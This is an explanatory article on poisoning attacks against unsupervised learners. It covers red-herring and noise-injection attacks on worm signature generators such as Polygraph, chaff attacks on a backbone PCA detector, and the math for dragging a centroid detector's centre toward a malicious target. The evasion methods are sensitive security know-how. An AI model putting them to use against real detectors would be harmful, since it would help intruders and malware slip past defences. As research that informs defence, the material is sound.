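# Poisoning attacks on anomaly detectors, clustering and other unsupervised learners

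## How systems learn what is normal, and how an attacker reaches the training data

An unsupervised learner is a program that builds a model from unlabeled data. Network operators use such programs to spot unusual traffic, plant operators to notice when pumps and valves behave oddly, malware analysts to sort new files into families, and social network researchers to find communities. In each case there is too much data, or the data are too new, for people to label by hand. Poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from so that the model is wrong. Unsupervised learners are vulnerable because much of their data comes from machines and people outside the owner's control. Researchers have poisoned worm detectors, traffic monitors, clustering programs and graph learners, almost always in the laboratory and on recorded or synthetic data.

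### Learning without labels

A supervised learner, such as a spam filter, trains on examples that a person has labeled. The labels limit what an attacker can do. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) compared two systems they had attacked: SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, and a detector of unusual traffic on a backbone network (the long-distance links that join smaller networks). They thought it unrealistic that an attacker could get users to label spam as legitimate mail, so they dropped every attack on SpamBayes that depended on it. The traffic detector uses no labels, and they allowed its attacker much more freedom.

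Most of the systems that researchers have attacked do one of two jobs. An anomaly detector learns what normal data look like and raises an alarm on data that deviate too far. Suppose an office wants to detect someone copying its files out at night, and over five quiet nights its computers upload 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 gigabytes. A simple detector takes the mean, 3, as its model of normal. It scores each later night by its distance from 3 and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold the office sets, say 5. A night with 6 gigabytes scores 3 and does not set off the alarm, but a night with 40 scores 37 and does. Real detectors use many measurements at once (the backbone detector reads the traffic on 54 links every five minutes), but they also have a model, a score, a threshold and an alarm. Operators commonly compute the threshold from the training data too, so bad data can distort both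 the model and the threshold.

Clustering groups items by similarity. Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013), in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, describe it as a function that takes a set of data points and returns a grouping. Some algorithms put each point in exactly one group, others give each point a probability of belonging to each group, and hierarchical algorithms return a tree of nested groups. Security analysts have used clustering to find repackaged Android apps and to generate antivirus signatures automatically. Clustering usually raises no alarm and has no separate test phase. The algorithm learns from the same data it groups, so, as Biggio and colleagues point out, an attacker can influence the result only by manipulating some of that data.

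### Misses, false alarms and the curve between them

An anomaly detector's false negative rate (FNR) is the share of attacks it misses, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items on which it raises an alarm. Suppose a test has five harmless items, which score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, and four attacks, which score 4, 6, 8 and 9. If the detector raises an alarm on every score above 5.5, it misses the attack at 4, for an FNR of 25 percent, and raises an alarm on the harmless item at 7, for an FPR of 20 percent. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 catches every attack but increases the FPR to 40 percent. Raising it to 7.5 eliminates the false alarms but misses half of the attacks.

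Moving the threshold trades one error for the other, so we learn little about the model itself from a single pair of rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate, which is 100 percent minus the FNR, against the FPR over all thresholds. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that guesses at random. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) also interpret the AUC as the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. The nine items form 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of an attack and a harmless item. The attack scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUC is 17/20 = 0.85.

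Even a low FPR can be a nuisance. A detector that gives a verdict every five minutes gives 2,016 a week, so an FPR of 1 percent means about twenty false alarms a week. A detector trained on clean data also misses some attacks. In the experiments of *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), one detector missed about 31 percent of attacks before anyone had contaminated its training data. The effect of poisoning is therefore measured by the rise in error rates above the clean baseline.

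These learners train without labels, but computing their false negative rate (FNR) or false positive rate (FPR) requires knowing which items were attacks. Blaine Nelson, one of the Berkeley researchers who attacked the backbone detector, describes a workaround in his 2010 dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*. He inserted synthetic attacks into recorded traffic to measure the FNR. Because the recordings might have contained unmarked anomalies, he counted traffic as harmless for the FPR only when it lay close to a smoothed version of itself. His FPR is therefore an estimate that leaves out harmless but unusual traffic.

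### Why detectors retrain

Normal behavior changes as an office hires people or a network gains customers, so a model built in spring can raise alarms on ordinary traffic by autumn. Operators therefore retrain at intervals, rebuilding or updating the model on recent data. Rubinstein and colleagues assume a detector that retrains every week, which is long enough to capture the difference between weekdays and weekends.

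Retraining gives an attacker a new chance each week. It also lets a small success grow, because the current model filters the training data for the next one. Rubinstein and colleagues retrained their detector each week on the data it had not flagged. An attacker who stays just under the detection threshold can therefore add items to the training data. The model shifts slightly toward them, so somewhat larger items pass the following week. Rubinstein and colleagues named this the Boiling Frog scheme, after the folk tale about a frog in slowly warming water. A boiling-frog attack is any poisoning spread over many retraining periods in steps small enough for the detector to accept as normal.

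An operator could keep all the old data, so that each new batch counts for less. Huang and colleagues note that the model then also adapts less and less to legitimate changes. They see a benefit in retraining too, since an attacker who has studied last month's detector may face a different one this month. In 2011 they still regarded retraining models securely as an open problem.

### The attacker: access, knowledge and capability

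An attacker can usually reach the training data without breaking into a database. According to *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, an attacker usually cannot change an existing training set but can often add new items to it, because web repositories and honeypots collect malware for training. A honeypot is a machine that deliberately exposes known weaknesses so that malware will infect it, so anyone who writes malware can send it samples whenever they like. Rubinstein and colleagues describe a network attacker who takes over customers' machines, or a router, at the point where traffic enters the backbone, and sends chaff, extra traffic meant only to change what the detector learns.

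There is little evidence of poisoning outside the laboratory. Nelson reproduces a few real emails that his colleagues received. They are full of unrelated rare words, contain no sales pitch, and closely resemble his own attacks on SpamBayes. He thinks some of them were probably attacks on his colleagues' filters, but he did not see as many as it would take to poison a large commercial mail service. Spam filters are also supervised learners, so the emails are at best indirect evidence about the poisoning of unsupervised ones.

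To compare attacks, researchers describe the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Biggio and colleagues divide knowledge into four parts: the data, the features (the measurements the program computes from each item), the algorithm, and the algorithm's starting parameters. An attacker with perfect knowledge has all four. One with partial knowledge might know the algorithm but not the data, and might collect a substitute sample from the same source, for instance by running a honeypot. Huang and colleagues used a similar scale for attackers on a network. An uninformed attacker adds chaff (extra traffic) at random. A locally informed attacker can read the traffic volume on the one link where the chaff enters. A globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, which they admit is impossible.

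Researchers study an attacker with perfect knowledge, even though no real attacker has it, partly because this shows how far an attack of a given type can go. The practice also comes partly from cryptography, where Kerckhoffs' principle holds that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. Huang and colleagues apply the principle to learning algorithms and assume that the attacker knows which one the defender runs, but they also warn that assuming an all-knowing attacker can make the threat look worse than it is. Results obtained with perfect knowledge describe the worst case rather than what is likely to happen.

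An attacker's capability is how many training items they control and what they can do to those items. The contamination rate is the share of the training data that is malicious or anomalous. Huang and colleagues distinguish two models of corruption. In the insertion model, the attacker can add a limited number of items with any content, as a spammer can with emails. In the alteration model, the attacker can change many or all of the items, but each only to a limited degree. The alteration model suits traffic measurements in which each data point covers the whole network's traffic over five minutes. The attacker cannot add a data point, but can add chaff (junk traffic) to what other people send. The setting also limits the attacker, since disguised malware must still run and a network link has a maximum capacity.

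The damage from poisoning can depend heavily on the kind of corruption. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, adding recorded attack samples to the training data badly damaged several detectors, while adding bounded noise to the feature values left the same detectors performing nearly as well as when trained on clean data. That result may not hold for noise larger than the experiment used.

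Biggio and colleagues put the whole description into one optimization problem:

$$\text{maximize } \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \mu}\,[\,g(A';\theta)\,] \quad \text{subject to} \quad A' \in \Omega(A)$$

*A* is the set of items the attacker starts with, which can be empty. Ω(*A*) contains every set the attacker can turn *A* into, so it represents the attacker's capability. θ is all the information about the target (the data, the algorithm and its parameters), and μ is a probability distribution describing the attacker's uncertainty about θ. The function *g* measures how close the manipulated items *A′* bring the attacker to the goal. If the attacker has perfect knowledge, μ puts all its weight on the true θ, so no averaging is needed and the attacker looks for the set in Ω(*A*) that scores best on *g*. Finding that set can still be very hard, and Biggio and colleagues use heuristics for hierarchical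 clustering.

### Availability, integrity and the blur between them

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) presented the first version of a taxonomy of attacks on learning systems, and most later work on poisoning uses its terms. Their fuller version, *The security of machine learning* (2010), ties integrity attacks to false negatives, in which hostile items get past the detector. It ties availability attacks to denial of service, usually through false positives, as when a merchant gets a competitor's customers blocked as intruders. Huang and colleagues, an overlapping group, instead described an availability attack in 2011 as one that causes so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes effectively unusable.

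The change of wording matters for the group's best-known case, the attack on the backbone detector. That detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which summarizes the traffic on many links by the few directions in which it varies most. The attacker adds chaff for a week or more so that a later flood of traffic, meant to knock a victim offline, goes unnoticed. The group has always classified this as an integrity attack. Nelson titled his chapter on it "Integrity Attack Case Study: PCA Detector", and Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Integrity Attack Case Study*, kept both the title and the classification. But Rubinstein and colleagues had found that with 20 percent chaff the detector's average ROC curve was close to that of random guessing, so it is hard to call the detector usable at any threshold.

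The nine items from before show how a narrow goal can do this. An attacker who cares only about the two attacks that scored 8 and 9 might poison the training data until they score 1.5 and 2.5, leaving every other score unchanged. At the threshold of 5.5, the FPR is still 20 percent, so the operator gets no more false alarms than before, but the FNR rises from 25 to 75 percent. An attack now outranks a harmless item in only 10 of the 20 pairs, so the AUC drops from 0.85 to 0.5, and moving the threshold will not restore it.

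The Berkeley group classifies attacks by what the attacker wants, so someone who classifies by the damage can label the same attack differently. It seems best to use "integrity" for attacks that let chosen malicious items through while the rest works as before, to use "availability" for attacks that make the output useless in general, and to accept that some attacks do both.

Integrity and availability violations are even harder to tell apart in clustering, because a clustering program has no "malicious" class whose members it could miss. Biggio and colleagues therefore redefine both terms. An integrity violation changes the grouping of specific items while disturbing the rest as little as possible, for example by hiding a few malware samples inside an existing cluster. An availability violation aims to worsen the clustering as a whole. By this definition, a malware author who ruins an entire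 clustering only to conceal one family has committed an availability violation. Biggio and colleagues also reserve "poisoning" for availability violations and call the hiding of items "obfuscation", whereas the Berkeley group uses "poisoning" for both kinds of attack.

### How much bad data an estimate can bear

Some learners fail with a single bad item, while others keep working until nearly half the data are bad. Statisticians measure this with the breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from its true value. In the earlier example of five nights with uploads of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 gigabytes, the mean and the median (the middle value) are both 3. If an attacker replaces the 5 with 1000, the mean rises to 202 and the median stays at 3. If the attacker uses a million instead, the mean rises to 200,002 and the median is still 3.

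A single bad value can move the mean by any amount, however many good values there are, so the mean's breakdown point is effectively zero in a large data set. The median can be moved that far only when about half of the values are bad. With two of the five nights at 1000, the median is still 3; with three, it is 1000.

The same goes for estimates of spread, which operators often use to set a threshold. The standard deviation of the five clean nights is about 1.6. With the 1000 in place it is about 446, and an operator who raises an alarm at three standard deviations above the mean would now let a night with 1,500 gigabytes pass. The median absolute deviation, which is the median of the values' distances from their own median, is more robust. It is 1 both before and after the attack. Nelson notes that its breakdown point of 50 percent is the highest possible for such a measure.

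An attacker can still move an estimate that has a high breakdown point. Replacing the 5 with 1000 in the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 leaves the median at 3, but replacing the 1 with 1000 moves it to 4. This shift is small, and a number larger than 1000 would not increase it, but a detector that retrains every week may let a patient attacker cause another such shift the following week.

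## Worm detectors of 2006 and why unlabeled traffic was attacked first

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine by exploiting a flaw in software that listens on the network. A filter at the edge of a network can block a worm by matching its signature, a pattern of bytes that appears in the worm's traffic and almost nowhere else. In the early 2000s experts wrote signatures by hand, usually hours or days after a worm appeared, which was too late to stop it. Several research groups built programs that derived signatures from traffic automatically, and by 2006 other researchers were working out how a worm could mislead those programs.

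### How Polygraph builds a signature

*Polygraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2005) generates signatures for polymorphic worms, which encrypt and rearrange themselves so that every copy looks different. Earlier signature generators looked for one long string shared by all copies, which a good polymorphic worm doesn't have. But Newsome and colleagues studied more than fifteen software flaws and found that nearly all of them force an attacker to send certain fixed bytes. For example, one exploit of the Apache web server has to contain the ordinary words of a web request and a two-byte piece of a memory address. Each of these strings also appears in normal traffic, but they almost never all appear together.

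Polygraph first uses a rough filter, the flow classifier, to sort flows (the reassembled contents of individual network connections) into a suspicious pool and an innocuous pool. The classifier relies on clues such as whether the sender has been scanning the network or whether the flow arrived at a honeypot, and no person checks the result. The learner then extracts tokens, which are byte strings that many suspicious flows share, and combines them into a signature. A conjunction signature matches any flow that contains every token. A token-subsequence signature also requires the tokens to come in a fixed order. A Bayes signature gives each token a score for how much more often it occurs in suspicious flows than in innocuous ones, and matches any flow whose total score exceeds a threshold.

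Polygraph built a conjunction signature from as few as three copies of the Apache worm. The signature caught every further copy and matched only 3 of 125,301 recorded web requests. A stray harmless flow in the suspicious pool would ruin such a signature, because the worm's tokens would no longer be common to all flows. Polygraph therefore clusters the suspicious flows first. Each flow starts as its own cluster, and Polygraph repeatedly merges the two clusters whose joint signature would raise the fewest false alarms on the innocuous pool. It stops when any further merge would raise too many. The Bayes signature needs no clustering, but it considers only tokens found in at least a fifth of the suspicious flows.

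Newsome and colleagues tested this with five worm flows and up to fifty harmless ones. The conjunction and token-subsequence signatures still missed no worms, and the Bayes signature failed only when harmless flows made up more than 80 percent of the pool. However, they had drawn the harmless flows at random from ordinary traffic rather than designing them to confuse the learner.

### Red herrings

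A year later, Newsome, Karp and Song attacked their own system in *Paragraph* (2006). Their attack exploited the way a conjunction signature keeps everything the collected copies have in common, whether or not the worm needs it. They called the unneeded tokens red herrings, an idea they had already sketched in *Polygraph*.

In the dropped red herring attack, the worm's author puts, say, 400 useless tokens into every copy. Polygraph's signature then requires all 400 along with the bytes the worm needs. Once the filters use that signature, the worm leaves out one useless token, and every new copy gets past until the learner collects one and removes the missing token from the signature. The worm then leaves out another, and this can happen 400 times. The worm has to detect when a new signature comes into use, but reacting late does it little harm.

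The randomized version needs no such information. Each copy carries each of α useless tokens with probability *p*. After the learner has collected *s* copies, the chance that a given token is in all of them is *p*ˢ, so about α*p*ˢ useless tokens end up in the signature. A new copy matches only if it has every one of those, which gives an expected false negative rate of

$$F(s) = 1 - p^{\,\alpha p^{s}}$$

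With 400 tokens, *p* = 0.995 and 100 collected copies, the signature contains about 242 useless tokens. About 30 percent of new copies contain all of them, so the filter misses about 70 percent. With 500 collected copies, it would still miss about 15 percent. Newsome and colleagues tried this with a working exploit for a web server, ATPhttpd. They hid the tokens in 800 bytes of padding that the exploit needed anyway, and the miss rates on 1,000 new copies matched the formula.

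They then calculated how far such a worm would spread. In their model, a million of the internet's 2³² addresses belong to vulnerable machines, and the worm picks addresses at random. The learner watches 1,000 addresses and updates every filter the instant a copy arrives. Between one copy reaching the learner and the next, the worm tries about 4.3 million addresses, infecting about 0.1 percent of the remaining vulnerable machines if no filter stops it. The learner can filter an ordinary polymorphic worm after receiving five copies, by which time the worm has infected 4,990 machines, or 0.5 percent. A worm with 400 dropped red herrings infects 330,000, or 33 percent, and the randomized version infects 305,000. Nobody tested these figures with a real worm, but the assumption of instant updates favors the defender.

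Clustering does not help, because every copy in the pool is the worm, and splitting the copies into groups only makes each signature narrower. Another signature generator, Hamsa, happened to do better because it stops adding tokens once a signature is specific enough. It missed 5 percent of copies in the setting where Polygraph missed 70 percent.

The Bayes signature also resists red herrings, because Polygraph sets its threshold from the scores of innocuous flows, which do not contain these tokens. Newsome and colleagues therefore devised the correlated outlier attack, which uses tokens that occur in normal traffic. Suppose ten tokens always occur together, in 5 percent of normal requests, and the worm puts a random three of them in each copy. Each token then appears in 30 percent of worm copies, six times its normal frequency. The Bayes signature in effect multiplies these ratios, so a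 harmless request with all ten tokens scores 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. If the bytes the worm needs contribute a factor of 40,000, a worm copy scores 40,000 × 6³, or about 8.6 million. Any threshold low enough to catch the worm now also blocks 5 percent of legitimate requests. Collecting more copies does not improve the signature. Newsome and colleagues expect that few sites would tolerate so many false alarms and most would let the worm through.

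### Noise injection

Red herrings work even if the flow classifier never makes a mistake. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, exploited the classifier's mistakes instead. Whenever their simulated worm tries to infect a machine, it also sends that machine a decoy flow that cannot infect anything. A honeypot records both flows. A classifier that detects scanning also flags both, because it flags everything the scanning machine sends. The attacker does not need to know which kind of classifier the defender uses.

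Each decoy has the same request format as the worm copy it travels with and a few random strings taken from that copy, but none of the bytes the exploit needs. The random strings (ten bytes in all in the experiments) hardly ever occur in normal traffic, while the exploit bytes shared by all worm copies occasionally do. Polygraph first merges the flows whose joint signature would raise the fewest false alarms, so it tends to join each copy to its own decoy. Two such pairs have only the request format in common, and merging them would produce a signature that matches ordinary traffic, so Polygraph stops without finding the exploit bytes.

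To spoil the Bayes signature as well, Perdisci and colleagues used two strings that are fairly common in harmless requests. "Firefox/0.10.1" occurred in 12.2 percent of the recorded requests and "shockwave-flash" in 11.9 percent. They cut both strings into all their overlapping nine-character pieces and put two-thirds of the pieces in each decoy. Polygraph scored the pieces as separate tokens, so a harmless request that contained either whole string gained points for it several times. With ten worm copies and ten decoys in the pool, the highest threshold that caught any copy of the worm also raised an alarm on 11.74 percent of the harmless requests.

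Perdisci and colleagues then ran the whole attack with five worm copies, 45 times with one pair of common strings and 20 times with another. The table gives the percentage of runs in which Polygraph produced no useful signature for each pair, in that order.

| Signature type | One decoy per copy | Two decoys per copy |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 73.3 / 65 | 88.9 / 95 |
| Token-subsequence | 60 / 40 | 73.3 / 90 |
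| Bayes | 100 / 90 | 100 / 100 |
| All of them in the same run | 44.4 / 20 | 62.2 / 85 |

Perdisci and colleagues conclude that 50 percent noise is enough to keep Polygraph from reliably producing useful signatures, far below the 80 percent its designers had reported it could tolerate. This holds in most of the tests for each signature type alone, but an operator who ran all the types would still have had a useful signature in 56 percent of the first set of runs and 80 percent of the second. The evidence against Polygraph is much stronger with two decoys per worm copy, which makes the pool 67 percent noise. The attack sometimes fails because two worm copies share an extra string by chance, and Polygraph then joins them despite the decoys. Polygraph's code was not public, so the researchers wrote their own version from the published description and tested it on university traffic recorded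 in 2004.

Newsome and colleagues argue that accurate labels would stop noise injection. A defender can get such labels by closely monitoring the vulnerable program as it runs and noting which flows take control of it, but this slows a server too much to use on all traffic. Perdisci and colleagues object that such monitoring mostly covers worms that attack applications, not the operating system. Monitoring can also reveal which bytes made the exploit work, and Newsome and colleagues recommend using this information to ignore red herrings.

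### How many mistakes an attacker can force

In *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) proved limits that apply to any learner that extracts signatures from traffic alone, including ones cleverer than Hamsa. Suppose the true signature consists of *n* tokens, and for each one the attacker arranges a group of *r* tokens (the true one and *r* − 1 false ones) that the learner cannot tell apart. There are then *r*ⁿ possible signatures. The attacker sends one flow at a time, and the learner classifies it and is then given the correct answer.

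If a signature has *n* tokens, each hidden among *r* candidates, the attacker can force any deterministic learner into at least *n* log *r* mistakes. With eight candidates per token, the attacker sends a flow containing four of the candidates for the first token and all the candidates for the others. Whichever answer the learner gives, the truth may be the opposite, and four candidates remain. Repeating this leaves two candidates and then one, so the learner makes three mistakes per token, or twelve for a signature of four tokens. A learner that makes random choices still makes at least half as many mistakes on average. The older learning algorithm Winnow makes at most *n*(log *r* + log *n*) mistakes, or 20 in this example, so the limit is not far from what a good learner can achieve.

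Learners that must avoid one kind of error do much worse. If the learner may never raise a false alarm, the attacker can make it miss *n*(*r* − 1) worm copies, which is 28 here. The dropped red herring attack does this, since the learner must start by requiring all 32 tokens and drop the 28 false ones one at a time. If the learner may never miss a worm, the attacker can force *r*ⁿ − 1 false alarms, or 4,095, because the learner gets far less information about the signature from a harmless flow than from a worm copy.

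These limits hold even when every label is correct, so better statistics on the same byte strings will not remove them. They weaken when the exploit looks unlike normal traffic. Venkataraman and colleagues define an overlap ratio *d*, the share of the signature's tokens that appear together in normal traffic. For learners that weigh and add up tokens, the minimum number of mistakes falls to the logarithm of *r* to base 1/*d*. If half of the tokens overlap, an attacker with groups of eight (*r* = 8) can be sure of causing only three mistakes, however long the signature is.

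The learner also eventually gets the right answer only because the worm keeps using the same exploit and the learner is corrected after every mistake. An anomaly detector that retrains on unlabeled traffic gets no corrections, so in that respect it is worse off than Polygraph, although the theorems do not cover such a detector.

### Why such systems invite poisoning

Honeypots accept any traffic, so a worm's author can write much of the suspicious pool. Polygraph's labels come from a program that may judge a flow by its sender, and no later step exposes a decoy. Labels are only part of the explanation, because red herrings travel inside real worm copies and so remain even in a perfectly labeled pool. The attacker's control over the examples matters at least as much.

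Attack-free training data are scarce too. Polygraph needs a sample of harmless traffic to estimate false alarms, and nobody can inspect 100,000 flows by hand. An attacker could plant harmless flows that match the signature of a worm not yet released, and Polygraph would then reject that signature as too general. In *Polygraph*, Newsome and colleagues suggested using only traffic that is, say, a month old. The attacker would then have to wait a month before releasing the worm, and operators might repair the flaw in the meantime. In *Paragraph*, they showed that an attacker can get around this defense by planting meaningless tokens before finding any flaw, then using them later in a correlated outlier attack.

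Normal traffic changes, so the defender has to choose between an outdated sample and a recent one that an attacker could have poisoned. Updating the signature poses a similar problem. The dropped red herring attack depends on the learner revising its signature, but if the learner never revised it, the worm could drop one token and evade the filter permanently.

Finally, an attacker benefits directly when a detector misses attacks, as the jump from 0.5 to 33 percent of machines shows. An attacker can also benefit from false alarms. Huang and colleagues describe an attack by Chung and Mok on Autograph, an earlier signature generator. The attacking machine scans the network until Autograph treats it as infected, then sends packets that imitate legitimate requests to a service. Autograph learns to block those requests, and the service's real users lose access.

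### Were these the first targets?

The theory dates from the late 1980s, when Michael Kearns and Ming Li studied learners that receive labeled examples, some share of which an adversary replaces at will. They proved that, for nearly any learning problem, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate of at most ε once that share reaches ε/(1 + ε). A learner that must be right 90 percent of the time can therefore tolerate at most about 9 percent malicious examples. Kearns and Li worked with abstract learners and did not attack any particular system.

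Among attacks on particular programs, those on worm signature generators came about two years before the 2008 attack on SpamBayes, a spam filter trained on human labels. In the SpamBayes attack, the attacker sends the victim emails containing a whole dictionary of words. The victim correctly marks them as spam, so the filter raises the spam score of every word in them and starts filtering out legitimate mail. In Nelson's experiments, adding 101 such emails to a training set of 10,000 made the filter unusable.

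Calling Polygraph an unsupervised learner is a stretch, though. Its raw input is unlabeled, but Newsome and colleagues describe the learner as working from two labeled pools, and only the clustering step that Perdisci and colleagues fooled clearly fits the definition. A clearer example from the same year is the retrained sphere detector of Barreno and colleagues, an anomaly detector that they analyzed mathematically and Newsome and colleagues call hypothetical. It seems fair to say that some of the earliest published attacks on the training data of specific security programs targeted programs that gathered traffic without human labels. Any stronger claim would depend on what counts as a label.

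None of these attacks was run against a worm detector in use. According to Newsome and colleagues, no automatic signature generator was widely deployed in 2006, and worms still sent out nearly identical copies because worm authors had no reason to vary them. Perdisci and colleagues argued that their attack would also work on Nemean, another generator, but did not test this. Spam filters were in wide use by then, but Huang and colleagues report that the known attacks on them mostly disguised individual messages rather than tampering with the training data.

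## Moving the centre of a centroid anomaly detector

Nobody corrects an anomaly detector that retrains on unlabeled data, so the damage from poisoning depends on how far each accepted item shifts the model. Researchers have calculated this exactly for the centroid detector, also called a hypersphere detector, which is one of the simplest in use. It computes the mean of its training data and raises an alarm on any item farther from the mean than a radius *r*. The office that compares each night's uploads with the mean of five earlier nights uses a centroid detector with a single measurement. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, list uses in intrusion detection, wireless sensor networks and jet engine monitoring. The method needs little enough computation to keep up with fast network links.

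The first analysis came out of a project on email viruses. Nelson and his Berkeley colleagues had built a program that learned what normal outgoing mail looks like and quarantined machines whose mail deviated from it. He writes that they never considered the possibility of malicious items in the training data. He then studied the sphere, which was easier to analyze than the detector they had built, and published the result with Anthony Joseph in 2006. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) also traces the question to the design of virus and intrusion detectors.

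### Dragging the center toward a target

The detector starts with *n* clean items. It accepts any new item within a fixed radius *r* of the center and recomputes the mean, and it discards anything farther away. The attacker wants to move this sphere until it includes a malicious item, the target, that starts outside it. Nelson and Joseph assumed an attacker who always knows where the center is and who sends all the traffic once the attack begins.

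The detector discards items outside the sphere, so they have no effect. An accepted item pulls the centre toward itself, but only the part of the pull directed at the target helps the attacker. The best place for an attack item is therefore the point where the straight line from the centre to the target crosses the boundary. The update moves this point slightly closer to the target, and the attacker puts the next item there.

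Suppose someone in the office wants to copy out 40 gigabytes in one night. The mean is 3 and the radius is 5, so the detector accepts anything up to 8, and the thief uploads 8. If the detector keeps all its data, the mean of the six nights is 3.83, and the next night it accepts 8.83. The thief keeps uploading the most the detector will accept. The center has to reach 35 before the detector accepts 40 gigabytes, which takes about 3,300 nights, or nine years. Now suppose the detector always gives the newest night one-fifth of the weight. The center then moves by 1 gigabyte a night, and the thief needs 32 nights.

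### Long and short memories

The difference comes from how much each new item counts. If the detector has *k* items in memory, a new one at distance *r* moves the mean by *r*/(*k* + 1). The first attack item therefore moves the center by *r*/(*n* + 1), the second by *r*/(*n* + 2), and so on. Let *D* be the distance the center has moved, measured in radii. After *m* attack items,

$$D = \frac{1}{n+1} + \frac{1}{n+2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n+m} \;\le\; \ln\left(1 + \frac{m}{n}\right)$$

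Solving for *m* gives the attacker's minimum effort:

$$m \ge n\,(e^{D} - 1)$$

The detector accepts the target once the centre has moved as far as the target originally lay beyond the boundary, so *D* is also that distance. The number of poisoning points the attacker needs grows exponentially with *D*.

A detector with a fixed window keeps only *n* items and drops an old one for each new one it accepts. In the simplest version, an attack item moves the center by *r*/*n* however many came before it, so *m* = *nD* and the cost grows only linearly. For a detector that starts with 1,000 items, the numbers are:

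| Target's distance beyond the boundary | Attack items if all data are kept | Attack items with a fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 197 | 180 |
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,413 | 5,000 |

The long memory is a strong defence against a target three radii out but almost no defence against one just beyond the boundary. The real exploits that Kloft and Laskov later tested were all just beyond the boundary.

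The formulas above assume that the detector updates after every item. Nelson also allowed it to retrain only *T* times during the attack, with all the data kept, and looked for the best way to divide the attack items among the retrainings. He showed that this is the same problem as stacking blocks so that they reach as far as possible over the edge of a table. The best plan multiplies the size of the training set by the same factor each time, and the attacker needs

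$$m \ge n\left[\left(1 - \frac{D}{T}\right)^{-T} - 1\right]$$

With 1,000 clean items and a target three radii out, an attacker who has four retrainings must send 3,000 items, then 12,000, then 48,000, then 192,000, for a total of 255,000. Ten retrainings reduce the total to about 34,400, and a hundred to about 20,000. Three retrainings are not enough, however many items the attacker sends, because the center always moves by less than one radius per retraining. This attacker therefore benefits from spreading the attack over more retrainings, as does the boiling-frog attacker on a backbone network.

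### What the long memory costs

Nelson regarded the exponential bound as good news for defenders, but the long memory also slows adaptation to legitimate changes. A detector that started with 1,000 items and has since accepted 19,000 will move its center by at most 1/20,000 of a radius for the next item, whether it comes from an attacker or a new customer. With a window of 1,000 items, the detector follows both real changes and attackers about twenty times faster.

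Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, concluded that keeping all the data defeats the purpose of an adaptive detector, so they analyzed the fixed window. In the 2012 paper, they suggested a large window as a compromise. With a window of 10,000, an attacker needs 30,000 items instead of 3,000 to move the center three radii, but the detector adapts ten times more slowly.

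### Choosing which old item to drop

A detector with a fixed window needs a rule for making room. Kloft and Laskov considered four:

- Average-out removes one item's worth of weight from the current mean, so the detector has to store only the mean.
- Random-out removes a stored item at random.
- Oldest-out removes the item that arrived first.
- Nearest-out removes the stored item closest to the new one.

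Average-out requires exactly the number of attack items in the table, which grows linearly with the distance the center moves, and random-out requires the same number on average. Oldest-out is somewhat worse for the defender under this attack because it first drops the clean items that hold the center back, although Kloft and Laskov treat it as similar to average-out. With oldest-out, the first 1,000 attack items move the center of a 1,000-item window by about 1.7 radii, compared with one radius under average-out.

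Nearest-out makes simple attacks less effective, because an attacker who keeps sending similar items to the same place mostly replaces their own earlier items and leaves the clean ones. A stronger attack chooses which item to replace. Each stored item has a Voronoi cell, the set of points closer to it than to any other stored item. In each cell, the attacker finds the acceptable point that lies farthest in the target's direction relative to the item it would replace, then uses the cell with the largest gain. A clean item whose whole cell ends up outside the sphere can never be replaced afterward, so the attacker has to remove such items before that happens.

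Kloft and Laskov simulated this attack on a window of 100 random points, with between 2 and 100 measurements per point, and inserted 500 attack points. The center moved at a steady rate in every case. Nearest-out did about as well as keeping all the data when there were two measurements, but no better than average-out when there were 100. Their rough explanation treats each cell as a small ball packed into the sphere. With 100 points and two measurements, each ball has a tenth of the sphere's radius. With 100 measurements, it has about 95 percent, so the attacker can place a point very far from the one it replaces. Security data usually have many measurements, which makes nearest-out a poor defense.

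### An attacker who sends only part of the traffic

So far the attacker has sent everything the detector receives, but a working detector also gets ordinary traffic, which pulls the centre back towards its starting point. Kloft and Laskov modelled each arriving item as coming from the attacker with probability ν and otherwise from a fixed distribution of harmless items whose mean is the original centre. They analysed the average-out rule, at first assuming that the detector accepts every harmless item.

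The best place for an attack item is still the point on the boundary in the target's direction. An attack item moves the center forward by 1/*n* of a radius. A harmless item moves it back, on average, by *D*/*n*, so the pull grows as the center gets farther from home. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)*D*. After *i* items, harmless ones included, the average displacement is

$$E(D_i) = \left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1-\nu}{n}\right)^{i}\right]\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

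The bracketed term rises from 0 toward 1, so the center never moves more than ν/(1 − ν) radii on average, however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5 percent of the traffic can move the center by about 0.053 radii, one with 20 percent by 0.25, and one with half by a full radius. An attacker with less than three-quarters of the traffic can no longer reach the target three radii away, which took 3,000 items before.

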